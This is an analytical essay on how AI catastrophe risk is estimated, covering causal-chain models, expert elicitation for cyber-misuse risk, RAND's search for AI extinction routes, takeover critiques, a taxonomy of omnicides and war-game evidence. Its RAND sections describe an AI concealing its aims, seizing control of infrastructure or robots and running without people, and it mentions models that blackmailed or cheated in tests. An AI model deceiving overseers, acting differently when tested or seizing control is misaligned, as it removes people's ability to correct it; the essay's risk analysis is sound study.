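Lifland has a more specific reason for thinking that survival is the harder outcome. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system will take over, but safety requires that nobody anywhere deploys one that does. With many developers, the chance that at least one fails can be very high, even though a reader may feel overconfident putting it at 95 per cent. Carlsmith agreed that his report could have emphasised this more, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse AI that works as intended.

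An analyst can at least estimate the chance of catastrophe with one chain and the chance of survival with another, then compare the results. If the first gives 5 per cent and the second 22.5 per cent, 72.5 per cent of the probability is unaccounted for. Anyone who found both chains convincing would know that one of them was missing routes to its outcome or had its later probabilities wrong.

### Getting the numbers from evidence

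The figures so far are one person's judgement about very large questions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a more systematic procedure for harms with clearer steps. It has six stages:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the type of harm.
2. Split each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate them for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
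4. Choose evidence of what AI can do, usually scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change as AI did better on those tests.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total risk.

The expected damage per year from cyberattacks is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of each step in the attack, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

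Deciding how finely to divide that chain is difficult. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But a list of specific steps will miss some ways the attack could succeed, which an expert judging the attack as a whole might have allowed for. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, so their combined estimates may not describe any possible attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing when they think an expert can estimate the step.

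The fifth stage relies on *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates of AI risk have to rely heavily on this method because there are few precedents. The paper notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same approach for power plants.

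The experts go through test tasks in order of difficulty. For each one, they suppose that it is the hardest task an AI can reliably do, and estimate how likely attackers with that AI would be to succeed at a given step. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They estimate alone, discuss their estimates as a group, and then revise them. When a new model comes out, an analyst can look up the estimate for its test score without asking the experts again. This saves a lot of work, because a single scenario can take experts up to a month part-time.

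To combine the estimates, a computer picks one value for each quantity from the ranges the experts gave, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. This method, called *Monte Carlo simulation*, produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure. In each run, the computer takes all its values from one expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the next, and mixing experts would lose that connection.

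The model still omits other connections. More people will probably attempt a crime if it usually works, but in the model the number of attackers doesn't rise with the chance of success. Murray and colleagues also warn that the method probably underestimates total damage if a few extreme events cause most of it, which is a serious limitation for studying catastrophes.

As a test, one of the expert reviewers received 12 probabilities, three of which had been deliberately falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This shows that he was paying attention and could spot a bad number, but not that the other nine were right.

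### An application to cyber misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems available at the time than without AI. It was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the chosen tests. AI contributed to the risk through all four quantities, so the models don't show one main cause.

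Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in just one of the scenarios. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100 per cent. The estimates also spread out as the test tasks got harder, so the experts agreed least about the most capable AI, which matters most for catastrophic risk. They also differed greatly in how confident they were in their own estimates.

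For the other eight scenarios, language models produced the estimates by simulating experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked for implausible values. Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with human ones and found that the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often much smaller increases in quantities, which made their total risk lower. The simulated experts' estimates were also more certain, especially for highly capable AI, which is a reason for concern because the human experts found the question so hard.

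The results for seven of the nine scenarios therefore depend mainly on the judgement of language models. These results may not overstate the harm, since the simulated experts tended to predict less of it than the human experts did. But even if the two groups agreed, both could be wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could find the particular figures they disagree with.

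### Routes that count as zero

A model includes no probability for a route that nobody has put into it. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term to a fault tree to represent causes they haven't identified. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they haven't included every path to success. They also choose scenarios partly by what has been common in the past, which could leave out entirely new kinds of attack. They defend this choice for a 12-month forecast, since new kinds of attack are probably only a small part of the risk over that period. The defence would be much weaker for a forecast covering decades.

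Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound for the same reason. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. Lifland allowed for a wider range of missing routes, including any existential catastrophe that AI brings about, and raised his estimate from 30 per cent to between 35 and 40. Neither addition is very large compared with their disagreement about the premises, although routes nobody has thought of are hard to allow for.

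Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, so a comparison of AI risks based on published numbers might leave out gradual disempowerment.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of an AI existential catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no past AI takeovers to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from, so an estimate is mostly personal judgement expressed as a number.

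Carlsmith's range of 1 to 40 per cent supports this objection, because a government might reasonably respond very differently to a 1 per cent risk than to a 40 per cent one. He thinks a rough number is still better than a phrase like "significant risk", because other people can see what he means and disagree with it. He also points out that anyone who tries to influence the future is already betting on how it will go. These are good reasons for researchers to publish their estimates, but weaker reasons for a regulator to base a rule on one.

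The objection has less force for the cyber estimates, because analysts can compare them with the damage recorded each year, whereas there will never be a yearly record of existential catastrophes to compare with a forecast. If a model predicts that AI will multiply yearly cyber damage by ten and the damage hardly changes, the analysts will know that something is wrong. This check is imperfect, because AI and the pattern of attacks are changing at the same time, which makes it difficult to tell what caused what.

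Safety rules in other industries sometimes require very precise estimates. American aviation rules, for example, require any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Current estimates of AI risk are nowhere near good enough for a threshold like that. Wisakanto and colleagues have proposed sorting AI risks into broad bands that span orders of magnitude. This would avoid false precision, but an estimate that runs from 1 to 40 per cent would still cross more than one band.

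Numbers can still help compare safeguards when nobody knows the absolute risk. If a measure halves the probability of one step in a chain and leaves the others unchanged, it halves the risk from that chain, whether that risk was 2 per cent or 40 per cent. Someone can therefore compare it with a measure that cuts the probability of a different step by a tenth without knowing the total risk. Murray and colleagues suggest using their models to find the steps that hold attackers back most and to decide where defenders should spend their money. The models can also show which uncertain figure affects the result most, and so which experiment is most worth running.

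This is probably the best use for the numbers at present, but it doesn't completely avoid the earlier problems. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk from a route that analysts put at 1 per cent, while a route they missed has a 9 per cent chance of causing the same harm. They will believe the safeguard has halved the total risk, when the actual reduction is only about a twentieth. A safeguard that reduced the known risk by less but also worked on the missing route might have been the better choice.

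A safeguard may also change the other steps. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans more powerful systems, and ten years later one of these gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, and they note that preventing any one accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They suggest comparing the chance of destruction under each safety strategy as a whole. That would require estimating how governments respond to a disaster that almost happened, which no test of an AI model measures.

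## Can the claim that AI could kill everyone be tested by trying to describe how?

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to work out the odds that AI will kill off humanity. People in the industry make personal guesses, which they call "p(doom)". Some use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Three researchers at RAND instead asked whether anyone could describe a way for AI to kill every human.

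### RAND's three routes

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the work, explains its design in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by looking for ways AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale changes to the climate).

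They didn't count a disaster that killed most people or ended civilisation unless it killed everyone. They also asked only whether AI could succeed, and not whether it would ever try.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, calls the study a war game. The study was closer to the causal-chain methods than to RAND's crisis exercises, because the researchers themselves worked out what each route would require.

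The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause, but they couldn't rule it out. They found no plausible way for AI to cause it with nuclear weapons. They couldn't determine whether a second scenario was a likely extinction risk. They thought extinction was physically possible in a third and called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". They didn't think any of the three could end in extinction by accident.

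### What an unsuccessful search proves

RAND's hypothesis covers every possible scenario, so one sound scenario would refute it, as long as AI made a real difference to the outcome. Because of that condition, the team could find a physically possible route to extinction and still not consider the question settled. A route that a human government could follow just as easily without AI is mainly a reason to worry about governments.

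A search that finds nothing supports the hypothesis only as far as the search was complete. Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose you start out 50 per cent sure that a workable route exists. A search that had an 80 per cent chance of finding any such route then finds nothing. The probability that there is one falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent.

If the search had only a 10 per cent chance of finding a route that exists, failing to find one lowers the probability that there is a route only slightly, from 50 to about 47 per cent.

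It is hard to say where RAND's search lies between these two. The team chose three threats that people commonly regard as existential risks, which is a sensible place to begin but limits the search to dangers somebody has already thought of. The researchers also describe themselves as sceptics who set their doubts aside for the project, and people who don't expect to find something may stop looking too early.

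They mostly judged the routes one at a time, but accepted that a capable enemy might combine several and that survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Judging each route by itself therefore overstates how hard it would be to cause extinction.

The choice of hypothesis also determines what an unclear result seems to support. RAND's hypothesis is not refuted until someone describes a conclusive threat. If the team had instead tried to refute the opposite hypothesis, that AI could cause extinction, the two unsettled routes would not have refuted that either.

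Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He supports AI safety research, which would also reduce smaller, more certain harms. The study didn't weigh the benefits of AI against the risk, so someone could accept all its findings and still disagree with him about a shutdown.

### Four requirements and four warning signs

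The most useful part of the study may be its list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- *An objective*: the AI would have to aim at human extinction.
- *Control of key physical systems*: it would have to operate the machinery that creates the threat.
- *Persuasion and concealment*: it would have to get people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
- *The ability to continue without people*: it would have to keep running after society began to collapse, because some people would survive the initial disaster.

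The team concluded that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these requirements. An event can't be more likely than something it requires, so the probability of each requirement is an upper limit on the risk. If there is at most a 3 per cent chance that an AI could keep itself running without people by some date, the chance of extinction by these routes before that date is also at most 3 per cent, however likely the other requirements are and however they depend on one another.

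This reasoning gives only an upper limit, because an AI that met all four requirements might still fail. If all four became likely, the limit would be too high to be useful.

Necessary conditions can also serve as warning signs, because a government can watch for the abilities any attack would need even if it can't foresee how the attack would unfold. AI's ability to keep running without people is probably the easiest to watch for. Data centres and power stations depend on human workers, and the RAND team thought the infrastructure AI relies on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. Replacing those workers would take many machines, which would be hard to hide.

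An AI could gain control of physical systems more suddenly. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update may one day be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. People would have bought these robots for ordinary reasons, so their spread wouldn't look like a warning sign.

Persuasion and concealment cause a different problem, because an AI that was good at hiding things could also hide its objective. Although a test that reveals a hostile aim is strong evidence of danger, finding none is much weaker evidence of safety. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that models may behave differently during tests. It lists deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a model copying itself without help) as warning signs that researchers have identified, but finds no clear consensus on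 which signs are best.

These abilities also come in degrees. AI systems can already persuade people of some things, and Vermeer writes that developers have seen a capacity for scheming and deception. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. An official who wanted to use the list would have to decide how much persuasion, or how much control over machines, should count as a warning sign.

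Moon has since helped to develop another kind of indicator, which doesn't require anyone to imagine a particular attack first. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three of these indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

### Does an AI have to want extinction?

The requirement that AI aim at extinction is the most disputed of the four. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence could destroy humanity without any malice. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they compare people's position to that of orangutans. Most humans wish orangutans well, but humans clear orangutans' forests because they want the land.

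RAND would presumably answer that some people would survive in remote places, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to go after them. The survival of orangutans supports this to some extent. But an AI that changed conditions across the whole planet for its own purposes wouldn't need to go after anyone. An AI might also decide to kill people to achieve some other goal, for example because they could switch it off. It would then have the objective RAND describes, even though nobody gave it that objective and it didn't start out with it.

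*Extinction of the human species* describes more generally what an extinction-level catastrophe would have to do. It would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to respond in time. None of these conditions requires an objective, and a large enough asteroid would meet them. The need for an objective therefore comes from the three routes RAND studied, in which somebody has to overcome many obstacles on purpose, and it may not apply to other routes.

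### Taking control first

A month after the study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, published an objection that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. In its view, the researchers had tried to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves.

The Observatory's main objection was that RAND had chosen the wrong threshold, because people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone they want to rule. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. That was roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, and it was enough to make the country surrender. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any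 length of time.

The example makes taking control look easier than it is. The bombing worked as a threat because a German army had already invaded and could destroy more cities. An AI would need an equally frightening threat, and the ratio doesn't account for what that would take. Britain fought on after German bombing killed more than 40,000 of its civilians in 1940 and 1941, a larger share of the population than in the example.

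Still, the Observatory is right that control matters. If an AI took power permanently but kept everyone alive, that would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, but it would fall outside RAND's study. The team set out to study only extinction, so this omission isn't a mistake, but it means the findings give no reassurance about loss of control.

The objection also weakens the conclusion that extinction would be immensely hard. Part of the difficulty is that people would notice what was happening, resist, and isolate themselves. An AI that already ruled them would face much less of this and wouldn't have to hurry or hide. Taking control would therefore help an AI meet some of RAND's requirements, but it would still need a reason to kill everyone and a way to carry on without people.

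The Observatory doesn't describe in detail how an AI would take control. It suggests that an AI could manipulate what people believe or pay them to do what it wants, but admits that all this is speculative. It also says that calculations would do little to prove or disprove such a scenario, and calls this an "inherently frustrating" feature of the subject. If so, the difficulty applies to its own claim as much as to RAND's.

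### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to demand a method. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website, gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. You can't predict its moves without playing as well as it does, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. They argue that with a smarter AI, it would likewise be harder to predict each step but easier to predict that the AI would get what it wanted. AI Frontiers reports that they call the details of the future "hard calls" and its overall direction an "easy call".

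If they are right, RAND's failure to find a convincing route is no comfort. A beginner who can't find Stockfish's winning line will still lose. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, people would have so little chance of finding the route that a failed search should barely change anyone's mind. But by the same reasoning, the takeover stories people do write can't be much evidence either, including the one that takes up one of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

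The prediction about Stockfish is safe because chess programs have a long record of beating people. Both sides also start with equal forces, under rules that allow only one winner. There is no such record of superintelligences competing with humanity, and that contest might have more than two sides. There could be several AIs with different goals. Some might be allied with governments, and some might prefer to bargain.

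Even in chess, a big enough starting advantage in pieces can make up for an enormous difference in skill. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an experiment by an amateur who would have had, at best, about a one-in-a-million chance of beating Stockfish in an even game. The amateur won 2 per cent of games when Stockfish started without a rook, about half without its bishops, and 90 per cent without its queen.

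However, Stockfish was not designed to play with missing pieces, while the program in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* was trained specifically for this. Its handicaps include starting without two bishops and two knights, and it still overcomes its disadvantage more often than not. The writer also almost always loses to a version that starts without a queen, though the program "isn't invincible". The first experiment therefore underestimated what skill could do with few resources, but neither result means that skill can overcome any disadvantage.

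RAND's requirements are roughly a list of what an AI would need. Anyone who says humanity would certainly lose is making a claim about how many of these things the AI would have, as well as how clever it would be. Yudkowsky and Soares make such a claim, arguing that an AI could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people, work without rest, and get money and human help over the internet. They believe these advantages would let even an AI about as clever as a "moderately genius human" defeat humanity. Someone who doubts this can therefore argue about particular advantages, such as how quickly an AI could get machines built, without predicting its whole plan.

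### Can anyone check the easy call?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easy it would be to make today's chatbots behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with this all along. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, and note that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

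A claim that nobody can test may still be true, but people who can predict an outcome can usually predict something about what leads up to it. An engineer who expects a neglected dam to fail may not know which part will give way first, but can predict that the leaks will get worse. So it is reasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for predictions of this kind.

Part of their argument can still be checked against existing models. They hold that training gives AI systems drives nobody intended, which should already be visible. Their evidence includes a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and the chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They think these cases fit the idea that AI systems have alien drives that mostly, but not always, coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism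 are all distinctly human, and rare in chatbots. The two sides agree on what happened but not on whether it was alien, which would be easier to settle if they had said beforehand what alien behaviour would look like.

The claim that a superintelligence would win is harder to test, because a full test would be the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can try out their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues doubt the divide is that sharp. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, when people could observe problems and correct them.

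Much of the dispute over testing depends on whether that stage occurs and how long it lasts. If it lasts for years, people will see AI systems resist control in some situations and fail to in others, and can revise their forecasts. If it is short, or if AI systems hide what they can do until they are strong enough, the decisive evidence will come too late to act on.

Testing the claim with mathematical models may also be difficult. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) looked for models for examining the claim that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They took no position on whether the claim is true. They identified several conditions a model must meet to be informative about the arguments for it, and found that each seems to make the model much more complicated. A model simple enough to solve may therefore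 leave out something the argument depends on. They concluded that, whether or not the danger is real, it might be "invisible to current scientific methods".

### Sorting by intention

RAND's list of routes can always leave one out. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) avoids this problem by sorting *omnicides*, events that kill all or almost all humans, according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. The killing is either unintentional or intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a smaller group of individuals, or an AI.

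Critch and Tsimerman wrote the taxonomy, published in July 2025, because people who hear warnings about extinction often ask "But how?" They illustrate each of the five categories with a story:

- *Unintentional*: people slowly lose control of an economy that ends up serving machines, and it stops providing for them.
- *States*: automated military systems escalate a conflict until nobody can stop it.
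- *Institutions*: technology companies and governments go to war.
- *Individuals*: a small group sets out to kill everyone.
- *AI*: AI systems that have taken power eventually dispose of the remaining humans.

They don't present these events as inevitable, and they give no probabilities.

The five categories cover every case because of how Critch and Tsimerman define them. In the same way, every lost wallet was either taken by somebody or not, but knowing that doesn't tell you where to look for it. The taxonomy can't show that any of its categories contains an event that could really happen. RAND's list might be incomplete, but it dealt with particular threats, so the team could investigate whether each one could cause extinction.

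The two also use "intention" differently. For RAND, an actor has to be seeking human extinction. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if somebody meant to kill anyone, even if the killing spread far beyond what they wanted. In their story about states, the leaders want to defend their territory, and none of them is trying to end humanity. Most of the omnicides in the taxonomy could therefore happen without anyone seeking human extinction, which RAND considers necessary.

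Some of this disagreement comes from the different thresholds, because "almost all" humans dying is an easier condition to meet than every human dying. If only one person in a thousand survived, about 8 million people would still be alive, and RAND wouldn't call that extinction. A war that got out of hand might kill almost everyone without anybody intending it, but nobody would have a reason to pursue the survivors. The machine-economy story challenges RAND more directly, because in it the conditions that keep people alive disappear everywhere. But Critch and Tsimerman present it as an illustration and give little evidence that events would go that way.

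The taxonomy can also hide what an AI did. Many events fit several categories, so the suggested rule is to assign each event to the first category that matches, and states come before AI. If an AI tricked a government into starting a war that killed almost everyone, the event would count as omnicide by a state. A reader who used the taxonomy to decide what to prevent might focus on relations between governments and overlook the deception that started the war.

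The taxonomy is more useful for checking whether a plan has gaps. A treaty between governments might restrain states but do little about a small group that wants to kill everyone, and neither a treaty nor better policing would stop an economy from gradually ceasing to provide for people. Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity has to avoid all five kinds of omnicide to survive. They deliberately propose no remedies, because someone has to hold any power to prevent an omnicide, and they consider who that should be a political question.

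## What would make a pathway believable?

Every event that kills almost everyone fits one of Critch and Tsimerman's five categories, but a category may contain no event that could actually happen. To find out whether it does, an analyst has to describe a particular pathway and check what supports it. How much support the pathway needs depends on whether the analyst calls it possible, plausible or probable.

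### Possible, plausible and probable

Suppose an engineer studies a power grid's safeguards. It is possible that they will all fail on the same afternoon, because nothing rules it out. If the engineer discovers that they all run the same software, a simultaneous failure becomes plausible, because there is now a reason it could happen. It becomes probable only if that software often breaks down.

Van der Helm noted in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* (2006) that people who study the future professionally often use these words interchangeably and would gain from choosing them with care. Ramirez and Selin wanted to loosen distinctions that the field had accepted for decades, some of which they considered unproductive, in *Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning* (2014).

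Many scenario planners ask participants for the most extreme plausible outcomes, and avoid the word "probable" because it might keep people too close to what has happened before. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the choice of word matters. They showed 264 graduates diagrams of what drives British house prices and deaths from COVID-19, gave them recent figures, and asked for a high and a low value at a later date. Each participant had to give either "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values.

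For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged roughly £193,000 with the word "surprising", £91,000 with "plausible" and £76,000 with "probable". The difference between the last two was barely statistically significant. For COVID-19 deaths, "plausible" and "probable" produced no clear difference. The participants weren't experts in either subject, whereas people in a real planning exercise usually are. Still, the word "plausible" seems to have done little to broaden the participants' thinking.

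An official who reads that an AI catastrophe is plausible may therefore take it to be fairly likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe planning scenarios as "plausible but not necessarily likely", but a reader can forget the second half of that phrase. The word can also mislead in the other direction. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that people judge plausibility by comparing a story with what they already know, so they may dismiss an event only because nothing like it has happened. If someone calls an AI takeover implausible because it is unfamiliar, that is weak evidence against it.

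A written scenario can show that a pathway is possible, if its events are consistent with one another and with known facts. It can also make the pathway plausible, if the writer gives a good reason for each step. A war game can make a decision plausible, because people in a similar position chose it. A causal chain shows which steps still lack support. But none of these methods can show by itself that a pathway is probable.

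### Why detailed stories seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two superpowers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

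These answers can't both be right. Any year with both an invasion and a suspension is a year with a suspension, so the two together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. The forecasters made it again when judging a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption. They gave the fall a probability of 0.22 per cent by itself and 0.36 per cent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

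The extra detail seems to make an event sound more likely by supplying a cause. In another experiment, 58 per cent of students thought that a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. Only 29 per cent made the mistake when the question combined one man's heart attack with another man's age, which removed the connection between the two facts.

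The forecasters have a partial defence. Each of them saw only one version of the question, and the invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first group hadn't thought of. If so, the first group's estimate was too low because they overlooked that cause, and the second group made no mistake. We can't tell from the experiment whether 0.14 per cent was too low or 0.47 per cent too high. The students don't have this defence, because they saw both statements side by side.

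Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, argued that results like these don't reveal real biases. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that people also make large, systematic errors when they judge how often something happens, not only when they judge the chance of a single event. But the wording of the question does matter. In the heart attack problem, 65 per cent of students made the mistake when they had to estimate percentages, compared with 25 per cent when they had to say how many of 100 men fitted each description.

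In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a committee votes to keep racing, AI systems take over the economy, and they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. That ending can't be more likely than the general claim that AI will kill nearly everyone by some route. But the general claim may seem less likely because it gives readers nothing to picture. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* uses the Istanbul experiment to warn that futurists could write detailed histories of the future that are far more convincing than they should be. The warning applies equally to the takeover story in his book with Nate Soares, although their argument rests on the outcome rather than the story's details.

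Ignoring every vivid scenario would be a mistake. People also tend to underestimate the probability of an outcome that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. A reader of one gripping story may therefore give that route too much weight and the others too little, so their estimate of the overall probability of catastrophe could be too high or too low. Details make a story less probable, but they also give critics something to check.

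### What war games are evidence for

A game can be even more persuasive than a story because players have to act and live with the results. Perla and McGrady think this experience can change how people behave in later crises, "for good or ill" (*Why Wargaming Works*, 2011). They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. But a game that the US disaster agency played in July 2004 doesn't seem to have helped it respond to Hurricane Katrina.

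People can be persuaded without evidence. In the late 1990s President Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about bioterrorism, which reportedly affected him more than anything from official sources. Around the same time, in March 1998, the White House held a war game on the subject. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting and asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. The money may have been well spent, but neither the novel nor the game was evidence of how likely an attack was.

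Robert Rubel, who chaired the war-gaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge people can gain from a war game "indicative" in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). At best, a game can point to things that might happen and to some of the causes that might connect them.

He is much more confident about gaps in a plan. In one game, players found that none of the American armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. In another, a state's emergency agency learned that federal help would come only if it made a formal request. These findings concern real budgets and procedures, so they hold even if the imagined war or disaster never happens. RAND's players found a similar gap when they didn't know how to reach the companies that had made the hacked robots, and an official could check it with a few phone calls.

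War on the Rocks' *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming* denies that war-gaming is a form of analysis. It says games are useful because they make leaders consider people and organisations that standard models leave out. Congress, for example, has more influence than anyone over which weapons the United States buys, but it doesn't appear in the usual assessments. A war game about AI can similarly remind a technical team that a frightened minister may matter as much as the AI model.

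Games are bad at showing how often something would happen, because organisers run most of them only once. Even if they ran one four times and it ended in disaster every time, the true rate of disaster could still be 50 per cent, since that rate would produce four disasters in a row one time in 16. The rate would also depend on the game's rules and players, and might be quite different in the real world.

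Luck can also decide a single game. Rubel describes one in which a small fleet heavily defeated a larger one after a run of lucky rolls, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. Five such rolls in a row come up about three times in 10,000. Analysts would recognise that result as an oddity if they had a thousand games to compare, but the class played only one. A few bad rolls for the AI character could likewise decide a game about an AI takeover.

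Findings that recur in different games can be weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people may take part or the games may agree by accident. Rubel knew of a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up. But organisers kept inviting the same senior experts, who would tend to make the same points each time. To illustrate accidental agreement, Rubel imagines two games in which players lose several ships of the same type. In the first, the umpires were studying that type of ship and paid close attention to its defences. In the second, they were studying how commanders handle reports, so the sinkings are little evidence about the ship. The AI games also draw on a fairly small circle of designers and players, so their shared storylines are weaker evidence than they would be if the games were independent.

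Umpires can steer a game more directly. In an open-ended game, they sometimes decide what situation the players must reach for the game to serve its purpose, then work out what must have happened to get them there. Rubel thinks such a game can still expose a flaw in a plan, but it can't show who would win. Players also tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, partly because nobody will die and partly because they don't have to worry about what happens after the last move. This is a reason to doubt that governments would use force as readily as players do in games about an AI race.

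Some of the AI exercises may not be war games by Rubel's standard. He considers an event a discussion if its only data are what the participants said. Insiders call this a BOGSAT ("bunch of guys sitting around a table"). The Ottawa workshop was openly a discussion, and RAND's "Day After" sessions come close to being one.

Designers also leave things out because they find them hard to imagine or embarrassing to include. Perla and McGrady call this the "sanitary fantasy". They doubt that anyone designing a game about the Iraq war before it began would have included American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, though the abuse changed how the Arab world saw the United States. An AI company helping to design a game might find it just as hard to include serious misconduct by its own staff.

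### When an assumption returns as a finding

In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, players on the brink of war had to decide very quickly or suffer catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to be quick and aggressive. This allowed the military players to strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The judgement afterwards was that fast decisions, made over computer networks, were very valuable. Rubel rejects that judgement because the national leadership behaved so unrealistically. The directors had in effect removed the main obstacle to fast decisions, and the game then seemed to prove that such decisions work.

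The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Dark Winter, a two-day exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. Two American research centres held it in June 2001, and the former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which made the epidemic almost impossible to stop. Nunn later told Congress that his fellow players had been "desperate".

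Perla and McGrady use Dark Winter as their example of a game "just getting it wrong". Milton Leitenberg made a similar criticism in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005). According to a Carnegie Endowment summary (2006), he compared the designers' figure of ten new infections per case with a historical average of three. The difference grows with every round of infection. If nothing slows the disease, a single case leads to 27 new cases in the third round at a rate of three, and to 1,000 at a rate of ten.

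The designers explained in an article about the exercise that too low a rate might encourage false assumptions and too high a rate would cause excessive concern. The historical record didn't show which rate was right. Scientific American pointed out that models of smallpox relied on data from Africa before 1977, and that the virus might behave very differently in a modern city where few people are vaccinated. The designers can't be blamed for not knowing the rate, but it is a problem that a single disputed number largely determined how the exercise turned out.

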